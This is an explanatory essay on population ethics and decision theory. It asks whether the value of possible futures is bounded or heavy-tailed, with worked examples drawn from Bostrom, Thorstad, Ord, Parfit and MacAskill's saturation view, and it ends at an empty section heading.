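# Is the moral value of outcomes bounded, light-tailed or heavy-tailed?

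## What it means for value to be bounded, light-tailed or heavy-tailed

Moral philosophers disagree about whether there is a limit to how good the world could be. Some think there is, and that beyond a certain point further happy lives or achievements add almost nothing. Others think value keeps growing as long as there is something to add. A related disagreement is about how much value varies among the futures that might really come about. Most futures that avoid disaster may be worth roughly the same, or a few rare ones may be worth more than all the rest together. The answers affect how much risk is worth taking for an extraordinarily good future, and what happens when someone works very hard to increase an imperfect measure of goodness. Many of the arguments come from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, and others come from decision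 theory. The terms "light-tailed" and "heavy-tailed" come from probability theory.

### Putting numbers on futures

An *outcome* is everything morally relevant about one way the world could go. A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The *value* of an outcome is a number that expresses how morally good it is. The *expected value* of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A prospect with a 1% chance of an outcome worth 500 and a 99% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 5.

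Ranking futures is easier than putting numbers on them, but gambles offer one way to turn a ranking into numbers. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought that is also part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), assigns value 0 to extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor. It assigns value 1 to a *best feasible future*, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. The value of any other future F is the probability p at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of a best feasible future and chance 1 − p of extinction. For example, a future has value 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of a best feasible future or extinction. A future with a value of at least 0.5 is called a *mostly-great future*.

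The same method can assign values outside the range from 0 to 1. If a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of some dystopia are together exactly as good as extinction, the dystopia has value −1, because the two values must average to 0. If a 50% chance of some even better future, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as a guaranteed best feasible future, that better future has value 2.

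All this assumes that the ranking of prospects is fairly orderly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, worked out the axioms it must satisfy. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects (completeness). Whenever A is better than B, it must also be better than everything worse than B (transitivity). If C is one of those worse prospects, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity), which guarantees that p exists. Replacing one part of a gamble with something better must improve the gamble, whatever its other parts contain (independence). If the ranking satisfies these axioms, there is a value function whose expected value ranks all prospects correctly. Only the function's zero and unit are conventional, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

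Broome's chapter *The Coherence of Good* (1991) defends the claim that moral betterness satisfies the axioms. Forethought treats completeness as a substantial assumption. Someone who thinks that certain futures are incomparable will find no p for them, so their view cannot be placed on the scale.

### Value and utility

*Utility* is the number a decision-maker assigns to an outcome when weighing risks, and it can differ from value. Suppose only lives saved matter and each counts the same, so value is the number of lives saved. A cautious decision-maker might still maximize the expected square root of that number. She would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain (utility 10) and an even chance of saving 400 or nobody (expected utility half of 20, also 10), although the gamble saves 200 people on average. Her utility rises more slowly than value, and utility could also have an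 upper limit even if value had none.

In that example, a headcount measures value without reference to gambles. The scale in *No Easy Eutopia* is not defined independently of gambles in this way, and philosophers have long argued about whether such a scale measures goodness at all. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, calls the missing step Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that the best prospect is the one with the highest expectation of good. Expected utility theory alone does not imply this. It implies only that there is some function whose expectation matches the ranking of prospects, and that function might or might not measure how good outcomes are. Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed this objection against the economist John Harsanyi, who from the 1950s had derived a form of utilitarianism from premises about risk.

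Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, takes Harsanyi's side. She argues that before decision theory, a word like "well-being" did not refer to any one precise quantity, so a scale drawn from gambles makes a vague word exact, and Harsanyi had no other exact quantity to confuse it with. She calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her subject is the well-being of individuals, but the point also applies to whole futures. Suppose a moral view holds that ten billion happy people for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of a trillion or extinction. One philosopher may say that, on this view, value is proportional to population and risk makes a prospect worse. Another, using the gamble scale, will say that a trillion people are worth only twice as much as ten billion. Both philosophers rank every prospect the same way. So anyone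 who calls value bounded has to say on which scale, though no scale is needed to say which gambles are better.

The better gamble also doesn't have to be the right one to choose. Forethought allows that someone might hope for a risky prospect because it is more valuable, yet think it wrong to impose that risk on other people. This distinction matters most for fanaticism, the thesis that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a good enough outcome.

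### How value grows with resources

People often conflate two questions when they ask whether value is bounded or heavy-tailed. The first is how much better a future becomes as a civilisation puts more matter, energy, space and time to good use, which is a question about the shape of the value function. The second is how probable each level of value is.

Views about value differ in how value grows with resources. On a *linear view*, twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. Each region of space and time then contributes its own value, whatever the other regions contain. Value can also grow with diminishing returns but without limit, as the square root and the logarithm do. Or it can be *bounded*, never exceeding some fixed number. A simple bounded example is R/(1+R), where R is the amount of resources. It always increases with R but never reaches 1. Going from 100 units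 of resources to 200 doubles value on the linear view, adds about 0.69 if value is the natural logarithm of R, and adds about 0.005 if value is R/(1+R). Forethought also considers views on which value grows faster than resources, but sets them aside as very implausible.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) sets out bounded total utilitarianism, a moral theory in which the value of an outcome depends on the total well-being of everyone who ever exists. Value always rises with that total but levels off below a limit. The limit is part of the theory, so it would hold in a world of any size. A linear view also has a highest attainable value if the reachable universe contains only so much matter, but it is still unbounded because a larger universe would have allowed more value.

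These distinctions don't determine which futures are likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a claim about likelihood, called Dichotomy, that possible futures cluster either near zero or near some high value, with little in between. One argument for Dichotomy assumes that value has a low upper bound, which nearly every surviving civilisation would come close to. Another doesn't require an upper bound. If the best use of resources is thousands of times better than nearly all others, then a future devoted to that use is very good and the rest are worth almost nothing by comparison. Opposite assumptions about the value function can therefore lead to the same pattern of probabilities. Forethought finds both arguments inadequate, but accepting either would be a substantive mistake rather than a logical one.

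### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end. How heavy it is depends on how fast P(X > x), the probability that a quantity X exceeds a threshold x, shrinks as x rises. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, uses the exponential distribution as the standard of comparison. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, meaning that for every positive rate μ, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows. Every other distribution is *light-tailed*.

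Four standard distributions show how much this matters.

| Distribution | P(X > 10) | P(X > 100) | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | light |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | light |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is the normal above) | 0.011 | 0.000002 | heavy |
| Pareto (exponent 1.1, minimum 1) | 0.079 | 0.006 | heavy |

Under the exponential distribution, each further unit on the threshold cuts the probability of exceeding it by the same factor. Under the Pareto distribution, each doubling of the threshold does so. With a Pareto exponent of 1.1, exceeding a threshold twice as high is a little less than half as likely, whatever the starting threshold. The lognormal, which tends to appear when many independent factors multiply together, lies between the two. Height and wealth illustrate the contrast between light and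 heavy tails. Nair and colleagues note that most American men are within ten inches of the average height, while fortunes differ by orders of magnitude.

They also warn that "heavy-tailed", "fat-tailed" and "power-law" mean different things in different fields, and that people often interchange them carelessly. A power-law tail, such as the Pareto's, falls like a fixed power of x. The lognormal is heavy-tailed but not a power law. The definition covers only the upper end of a distribution, but we can apply it to catastrophically bad futures by using the negative of value.

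### One set of futures, several value functions

Suppose the resources R that a future civilisation puts to good use follow a Pareto distribution, P(R > r) = r^(−1.1) for r above 1. This distribution is an illustration, not an estimate. Half of futures have R below 1.9, one in a hundred has R above 66, and the mean is 11.

If value equals R, it has the same heavy tail. The best 1% of futures have an average value of about 724, so they contribute 0.01 × 724, or 7.24, of the expected value of 11, which is 66%.

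If value is the natural logarithm of R, it exceeds v exactly when R exceeds e^v, which has probability e^(−1.1v). Value therefore follows an exponential distribution, although resources still follow a Pareto distribution. In any exponential distribution that starts at zero, the top 1% hold 0.01 × (1 + log 100), or about 5.6%, of the total.

Finally, let value be R/(1+R). Every future is then worth at least 0.5 but less than 1, and the average is 0.68. The best 1% of futures average about 0.99 and contribute 1.5% of expected value, only slightly more than their 1% share of the probability.

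The table also includes the square root for comparison. Its last column gives the median future's value as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future, which has an R of about 4,300 here.

| Value | Growth with resources | Tail of value | Held by top 1% | Median future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | linear | heavy | 66% | 0.0004 |
| √R | diminishing, no limit | heavy | 8% | 0.02 |
| log R | diminishing, no limit | light | 6% | 0.08 |
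| R/(1+R) | bounded | light | 1.5% | 0.65 |

The futures and their probabilities are the same in every row. On the linear view the median future is close to worthless beside the best, and on the bounded view it is mostly great. (The percentages do depend on where zero lies. With log R, a future with the minimum of resources counts as no better than extinction. Moving the zero would change the shares, but it would not turn a heavy tail into a light one.)

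Log R also shows that an unbounded value function can have a light-tailed distribution. The same is true of a linear function if R is exponentially distributed from zero, in which case the top 1% would again hold 5.6%. A heavy tail need not mean much concentration, as the square root shows. Concentration depends strongly on the exponent: when value equals R, raising the exponent from 1.1 to 2 reduces the top 1%'s share from 66% to 10%. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly notes that a heavy-tailed distribution of the value that different uses produce per unit of resources does not establish that the best uses are vastly better than the likely ones.

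A bounded quantity is always light-tailed, since the probability of exceeding the bound is zero, but it can still be very unevenly distributed. *No Easy Eutopia* gives a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so value can never exceed 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of only 0.03, while about one in a thousand reaches 0.48. The top 1% of futures account for about 12% of expected value, twice their share under log R, which is unbounded. With ten factors, they account for about 32%.

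Similarly, we can keep the Pareto law and the linear view but assume that no future can use more than ten billion units of resources, so any larger R counts as ten billion. Value then has a maximum, so its tail is light by the strict definition, but the top 1% of futures still hold 62% of expected value, against 66% without the cap. The definition depends only on what happens as the threshold goes to infinity, and nothing in a finite world gets that far. So a claim that the value of the future is heavy-tailed, if it is about physically possible futures, has to mean that value behaves like a Pareto or lognormal quantity over the possible range. The width of that range matters, because with a cap of 1,000 units the top 1% would hold 37%.

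## How much value the future could hold

On a linear view, the range of possible values is as wide as the range of what a future civilisation could do, which is enormous. If humanity never leaves Earth, the planet stays habitable for another billion years, and 10 billion people live in each century, then 10¹⁷ people are still to come, more than ten million for every person alive today.

Settling other star systems would raise the number much further. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around the Milky Way, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. With 10 billion people around each star, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. His larger figure assumes that minds can run on computers. He estimates that one star could support 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain's computing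 power is 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. Each star could then run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so every century of delay in settling it would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives.

A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gave totals for Earth and for the whole accessible universe. In the table, a hundred years counts as one life.

| Assumption | Future lives |
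|---|---|
| A billion people at a time, on Earth only, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological people across the accessible universe | 10³² |
| Simulated people across the accessible universe | 10⁵² |

Bostrom uses these numbers to argue about *existential risks*, his term for risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) would save 100 million lives in expectation. The larger totals dominate the calculation even for someone who doubts them. If someone gives the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being right, that chance still contributes 10⁵⁰ expected lives, which is 10³⁴ times the Earth-only total.

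The argument favours safety over speed. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. Later cosmological calculations support this. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) finds that about 20 billion galaxies, with 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, are still within reach. The expansion of space carries about three of these galaxies out of reach every year, so a delay of 10 million years would lose only about 0.2% of them.

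The argument works only if humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving long enough to produce these lives. Humanity must also settle space, or the total falls back to 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷. Future lives must count as much as present ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, everyone born over the next billion years would count for about as much as 10 billion people today, which is one century's population. Value must add up across lives, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, however many other people there are. Finally, the lives must be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption for such an advanced civilisation.

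Bostrom allows that value might not be strictly additive. Diversity might be part of what makes a future good, and might bring diminishing returns as the population grows. His conclusion still holds if some other significant part of value keeps adding up. It is less secure on a view that cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, he estimated in 2003, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss roughly comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease. The stakes become astronomical again only if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe.

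### A constant risk of extinction

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, grants all the moral premises and questions the one about survival. He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, each century carries the same probability r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

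V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

This is a geometric series that sums to V = v(1 − r)/r. Thorstad takes 20% as a typical pessimistic estimate of the risk this century. Ord estimates one in six, and the median answer at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. If r is 20%, V is 4v, so the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one.

Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it brings v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, because the survivors face the same prospects as people now. The total is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The project therefore adds fr × v/r = fv in expected value.

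The gain from halving this century's risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. When r is 20%, surviving the century is worth 5v, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, for a gain of 0.5v. When r is 2%, survival is worth 50v, but halving the risk raises the chance by only one percentage point, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain at most v.

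If v is the value of 10 billion lives, lowering a 20% risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 500 lives in expectation. If surviving this century guaranteed the full 10¹⁷ lives, the same reduction would save a billion. The first figure is smaller only because the survivors would still face later dangers.

More generous assumptions about growth raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to elapsed time, to its square, or to its cube, which might describe a civilisation expanding in every direction at a fixed speed. With r at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.5v, 4.5v or 60.5v. The cubic figure rises to about 73,500v with r at 2%, so growth makes the reduction extremely valuable only if risk is also low. If value does not grow and r starts at 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every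 century, for ever, is worth only five-ninths of v.

### If the danger passes

Defenders of the astronomical argument usually reply that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after inventing technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that those which survive it become much safer. Suppose risk stays at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then falls for good to a lower level s. A safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now gains

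fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers the dangerous period and can't exceed v. The second is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, times the value of the safe future. In Thorstad's results for r = 20% and f = 10%, the total depends heavily on N and s.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
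|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is one in ten million per century, so that safe civilisations last a billion years on average, the same formula gives 160,000v.

Thorstad doubts that such a large fall in risk is coming. Ord and others hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts lack detail. Unifying the world politically, for instance, would give governments a larger stake in human survival, but India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so their governments' stake would grow less than sevenfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, rich societies spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists blame technology.

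Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad sees no reason why an engineered pandemic that killed everyone on Earth would spare a colony on Mars. (He leaves aside the suggestion that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period by bringing civilisation under a single controller.) Settlement on a much larger scale is more promising. Ord compares a civilisation spread over many galaxies to a species, which outlives its individual members. In about 150 billion years the expansion of space will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, so no disaster will be able to spread between them. Thorstad accepts that distance may protect remote descendants, but spreading that far would take many millennia, and the table shows how quickly a long dangerous period reduces the gain.

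The reply doesn't need a fall in risk to be likely, though. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online response, objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that risk will never fall almost to zero, and that such confidence is hard to justify. Using the numbers above, a 1% credence in the scenario worth 160,000v adds 1,600v to the expected gain. For the scenario to add less than 0.1v, the gain in the constant-risk model, its probability would have to be below about one in 1.6 million. Thorstad's criticisms are good reasons to think the scenario unlikely, but they don't justify a probability that low.

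### Uncertainty about the level of risk

Uncertainty about risk also changes the tail of the distribution of humanity's lifespan. If r is known, the chance of lasting at least t centuries is (1 − r)^t. This is a geometric distribution, which is light-tailed like its continuous counterpart, the exponential. If r is 20%, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Now suppose that nobody knows r, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of lasting t centuries is the average of (1 − r)^t over all those values:

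∫₀¹ (1 − r)^t dr = 1/(t + 1).

The chance of lasting 100 centuries is now about 1%. The tail is heavy, falling off like a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. The expected number of centuries is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. This is true even though the average value of r is 50%, far worse than Thorstad's pessimistic figure. If r were known to be 50%, the expected number would be one century.

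For any fixed r above zero, the length of the future has a light tail. Averaging over the possible values of r produces a heavy tail, because the lowest risks account for nearly all the very long futures. Lasting 1,000 centuries is realistic only if r is around one in a thousand or lower, and the chance that r is that low is about one in a thousand.

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) obtains the same kind of tail in continuous time for any uniform distribution of risk that starts at zero. The Lindy effect is the observation that things which have lasted a long time tend to last longer still. Under the uniform distribution above, the chance of extinction in the next century, given survival for t centuries, is 1/(t + 2). This chance falls as t rises, even though the true risk is constant, because long survival is evidence that the risk was always low. The tail can remain heavy even if the true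 risk rises as a power of time, but not if it rises exponentially. The effect also requires some credence in risks arbitrarily close to zero. If r certainly exceeds some positive minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential.

The general point that uncertainty about a parameter thickens tails is best known from the work of the economist Martin Weitzman. In 1998, as Ord recounts, Weitzman showed that someone unsure which constant discount rate to use should apply a rate that declines over time. The mathematics is the same as for an unknown constant risk. He later applied the idea to catastrophic climate change. For a simple example, take a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is known, the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean is 8 × 10⁻²⁴. If the standard deviation is instead estimated from four observations around a known mean, the chance that the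 next value is more than ten estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 0.0003.

Uncertainty about the type of distribution has a similar effect, as Forethought observes. Suppose someone is 99% confident that a quantity follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and 1% confident that it follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1. Their probability that it exceeds 100 is about 0.00006, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if they were certain of the exponential. Almost all of that probability comes from the Pareto distribution, even though they consider it unlikely.

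However, a heavy tail need not make the expected value astronomical. Ord warns that when a mean depends on durations far longer than any yet observed, an unforeseen cut-off can change it completely. In the uniform example, if nothing can last longer than a billion years, the mean duration drops from infinity to about 16 centuries. With a constant value v per century, the expected value of the future is then about 16v. If the value of each century instead grows in proportion to elapsed time, the expected value under the same cap is about ten million v.

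Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk also doesn't answer Thorstad's argument about reducing risk. In his basic model, the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is fv whatever the value of r, so averaging over possible values of r still gives fv. The gain becomes astronomical only if later risk might be much lower than present risk, or later centuries might be worth much more than this one.

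### The limit on reachable resources

The growth in value has a physical limit too. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and according to Ord a signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light could never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Less than 5% of observable galaxies lie within that distance. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about a thousandth as much matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

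It is very uncertain how much of this a civilisation could use. Dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up about 98% of all matter, and neither may be usable. On the other hand, stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Computation might also take far less energy in a colder universe, since the minimum energy to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. Waiting 500 billion years could in principle allow a trillion times as much computation from the same energy, though Ord cautions that other limits may apply first.

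All these quantities are finite. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, conclude that no civilisation can last for ever if the accelerating expansion continues as current evidence suggests. So value has a practical maximum even on a linear view. But Bostrom's estimates range from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² lives, and value can roughly follow a Pareto distribution across those 36 orders of magnitude before it reaches the limit.

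The universe may be far larger than the part within reach. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) derives a prior distribution for its volume, meaning one adopted before considering the evidence. The density of this distribution falls as volume to the power −5/3, so the chance of exceeding a given volume falls only as that volume to the power −2/3. This is slow enough to make the mean infinite. A heavy tail is therefore plausible for the total value in the universe, but most of that value would lie where human choices have no effect.

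Someone could still give some credence to physics without the limit. Ord stresses that the standard cosmological model is well supported but not settled, and that his limits may not hold if the expansion stops accelerating. Even under that model, a civilisation that could extract energy from dark energy, which drives the acceleration, would have a supply that grew for ever. Krauss and Starkman mention the speculative possibility of moving life or information into new "baby universes". On a linear view, any credence in such possibilities removes the practical maximum. Suppose someone gives them a one-in-a-billion probability and thinks that, if they are real, the chance of reaching more than x units of value falls as 1/x. The expected value of the future is then infinite, which many philosophers treat as a paradox, and outcomes under ordinary physics contribute only a finite amount to it.

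## Moral views with and without a ceiling on value

A civilisation with more resources can support more good lives, so whether value has a ceiling depends largely on what one more happy life adds to a world that already has many. Population ethicists usually describe an outcome as a list of numbers, one for each person who ever lives, measuring that person's lifetime welfare. Zero stands for a life that is neither worth living nor worse than nothing. Justice and culture may matter too, but Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that philosophers can hold them fixed while comparing populations.

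### What one more life adds

Let n be the number of people who ever live and a their average welfare. Four kinds of view give different formulas for the value V of the outcome.

- On the *total view*, V = n × a. An added life contributes its own welfare, whatever else the world contains.
- On a *critical-level view*, V = n × (a − c). An added life contributes its welfare minus a fixed number c. Defenders usually set c above zero, so a life that is worth living but falls below c makes the world worse.
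- On the *average view*, V = a. An added life improves the world only if it is better than the average life.
- On a *variable-value view*, V = a × g(n), where g always rises with population but flattens out below a fixed limit.

Hurka (1983) and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) developed variable-value views. In *Value and population size*, Hurka began from the common thought that adding people is worth more when the population is small than when it is large.

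The table shows all four formulas applied to three populations, with people counted in billions, c = 5 and g(n) = n/(n + 10). Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

| View | A: 10 billion people at welfare 100 | B: 1 trillion people at welfare 100 | Z: 1,000 trillion people at welfare 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Critical-level | 950 | 95,000 | −4,000,000 |
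| Average | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Variable-value | 50 | 99 | 1 |

Only the total view ranks Z first. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave the name Repugnant Conclusion to the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. A variable-value view avoids this conclusion because g has a limit, so Z's value in the table can't reach 1 however many people it contains. A critical-level view with c above zero also avoids it but has no ceiling, so enough lives just above c would still be better than A or B.

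With the g used here, the variable-value formula reduces to total welfare divided by n + 10. This is the average welfare the world would have if it contained another ten billion people at welfare 0. An added life therefore improves the world only if its welfare is above the current V, which is 50 in A and 99 in B. Adding a billion people at welfare 100 raises the value of A by 2.4 and that of B by 0.001.

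The average and variable-value views limit only how much the number of people can add to an outcome's value, so they have a ceiling only if there is also a limit to how well off one person can be. MacAskill made a similar point in an online symposium in 2025. If a single being's welfare could grow in proportion to its resources, a civilisation could give that being everything, and average welfare would then grow in proportion to resources too.

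Every alternative to the total view in the table avoids Z but violates the Mere Addition Principle, which says that adding people with lives worth living, while affecting nobody else, never makes the world worse. These alternatives also imply what Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing is sometimes better than adding people whose lives are worth living. For example, with c at 5, adding a million people at welfare 1 lowers total value by 4 million, while adding 100,000 people at welfare −20 lowers it by only 2.5 million.

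A moral view can put a ceiling on value without violating the Mere Addition Principle. Theodore Sider (1991) described a view that counts the best-off person's welfare in full, divides the next person's by a constant r slightly above 1, the next by r², and so on. Every good life then adds something, but if everyone has the same welfare, their combined value can't exceed that welfare times r/(r − 1). However, the view favours the better off. If r is 1.1, a world with one person at 100 and one at 20 is worth 118, while a world with both at 61 is worth 116, even though the second world is more equal and has more total welfare. Sider offered the view only to prove that a ceiling is compatible with the principle.

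### From separability to linear value

The main argument against a ceiling requires four premises. It starts from the idea that the best choice for the future shouldn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived or how many aliens there are in distant galaxies.

1. *Separability.* Suppose some population Z will exist whatever anyone does. Then X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. This is the definition in Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*.
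2. *Comparability.* Any two outcomes are comparable, and no good is so superior that no number of lesser goods could outweigh it.
3. *Risk.* When outcomes are uncertain, the better prospect is the one with the higher expected sum of the contributions that lives make.
4. *Replication.* A civilisation with more resources can go on producing lives as good as those it already has.

The first two premises, with some technical assumptions, imply that outcomes are ranked by a sum of contributions, one from each life. A life's contribution need not equal the person's welfare, since a view might give extra weight to the badly off. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved a theorem of this kind in which only critical-level views satisfy the premises. The total view is the critical-level view with c equal to zero. The third premise makes the sum a measure of value on the scale drawn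 from gambles, and the fourth lets it grow in proportion to resources, which results in a linear view.

Average and variable-value views reject separability, whereas Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, rejects comparability. He proposes that each life worth living adds value that never diminishes, but that enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones. Real numbers can't represent this, because the total value of the drab lives would have to be both unlimited and smaller than some fixed number. Parfit concludes that such values don't lie on a numerical scale, and that many comparisons between very different lives are imprecise.

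Bounded total utilitarianism rejects only the third premise. It ranks outcomes exactly as the total view does, so it still implies the Repugnant Conclusion that Z is better than A. But it lets the value of outcomes level off, which helps someone who wants to avoid reckless gambles. Remote populations don't affect its ranking of outcomes, though they can affect its ranking of gambles.

The fourth premise is the hardest to reject at large scales, since one region of the universe is much like another. Cooperation and trade might make a larger civilisation more productive per unit of resources, but Forethought assumes that these gains eventually level off. Someone could also deny that a second life of the same quality is worth as much as the first, but that means rejecting separability.

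### Reasons to accept a ceiling

In the same 2025 symposium, MacAskill suggested that bounded value is arguably the common-sense view. He described a future in which a very large and very happy population enjoys complete scientific knowledge, peace and a restored Earth, but never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. About 10²² stars are within reach, so on a linear view this future would have less than one part in 10²² of the value that an ideal society could achieve by settling them all. On that view, a one-in-10²² chance of the larger society, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of the smaller one. MacAskill found this wild, and more troubling than any other problem for classical utilitarianism.

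Linear views also face a difficulty when the probabilities aren't tiny. On a linear view, a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a similar society 20 times the size is worth twice as much as the solar-system future. MacAskill found choosing this gamble problematic too. He thought that if common sense is the reason for a ceiling, the ceiling must be low enough that the solar-system future is already more than halfway to it. But he also found views with diminishing value really problematic, and said he had no positive view he was excited about. He thought that even with a ceiling, much more value would be at stake in the long-term future than in this century.

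Intuitions about such large numbers may be unreliable. Forethought cites evidence that how much people will pay for a charitable programme often doesn't depend on how many people it helps. If that is simply a mistake, common-sense views about galaxies could rest on the same mistake. Parfit considers and rejects a similar explanation of the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. He grants that many people underestimate what natural selection can achieve over millions of years, but says we don't need to imagine billions of drab lives to understand the belief that no number of them would be enough.

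Diminishing returns in everyday goods can also make a ceiling seem more obvious than it is. An extra $1,000 does far more for someone with $1,000 than for someone with $100,000, because people meet their most urgent needs first. Money is an instrumental good, valuable for what it brings about. If resources and population both double, each person has as much as before, so the diminishing usefulness of money gives no reason to think that the added people matter less than the original ones. A ceiling on final value, the value things have for their own sake, requires the stronger claim that a life adds less to the world because other people exist, even if it is just as good for the person living it.

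The value of variety might explain why value would have a ceiling. People value the original of Michelangelo's *David* more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), an essay by MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, applies this idea to lives and experiences. It compares a world of excellent and very different lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person. The total, critical-level and average views all rank the world of copies higher because it has more welfare. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better.

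His theory arranges possible experiences by similarity, like hues on a colour wheel. Each good experience brightens its own point and the points nearby, but every point has a maximum brightness, so each further near-copy adds less. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences. In a toy version with nine kinds of experience on a three-by-three grid, a cell that receives a total welfare of x contributes x/(1 + x). One kind of experience can brighten at most six cells, so a world containing only copies of one experience always has a value below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

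Variety alone doesn't put a ceiling on value. Even if each kind of experience has limited value, an endless supply of new and equally valuable kinds would make total value unlimited. The same is true of achievements that need doing only once, unless their number is limited. The theory therefore also assumes that the value available from all kinds together is finite. Forethought allows that someone might adopt this assumption partly because the resulting theory is attractive.

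The ceiling might also be far out of reach. MacAskill thinks that approaching it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Even a joyful and very diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were broadly human. So a theory based on variety can have a ceiling without supporting the intuition that a flourishing solar system is already close to ideal.

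Critics have also suggested that variety may not matter for its own sake, but only because it helps people explore and learn, or because a varied future is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what is valuable. MacAskill replies that most people would prefer a long life full of different wonderful experiences to endless repetitions of the best one, even if they would never get bored. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that the same objection would rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. He presents his theory as an alternative for people who dislike the total view's implications, and doesn't claim that it is better than the total view.

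### Remote populations and crowded worlds

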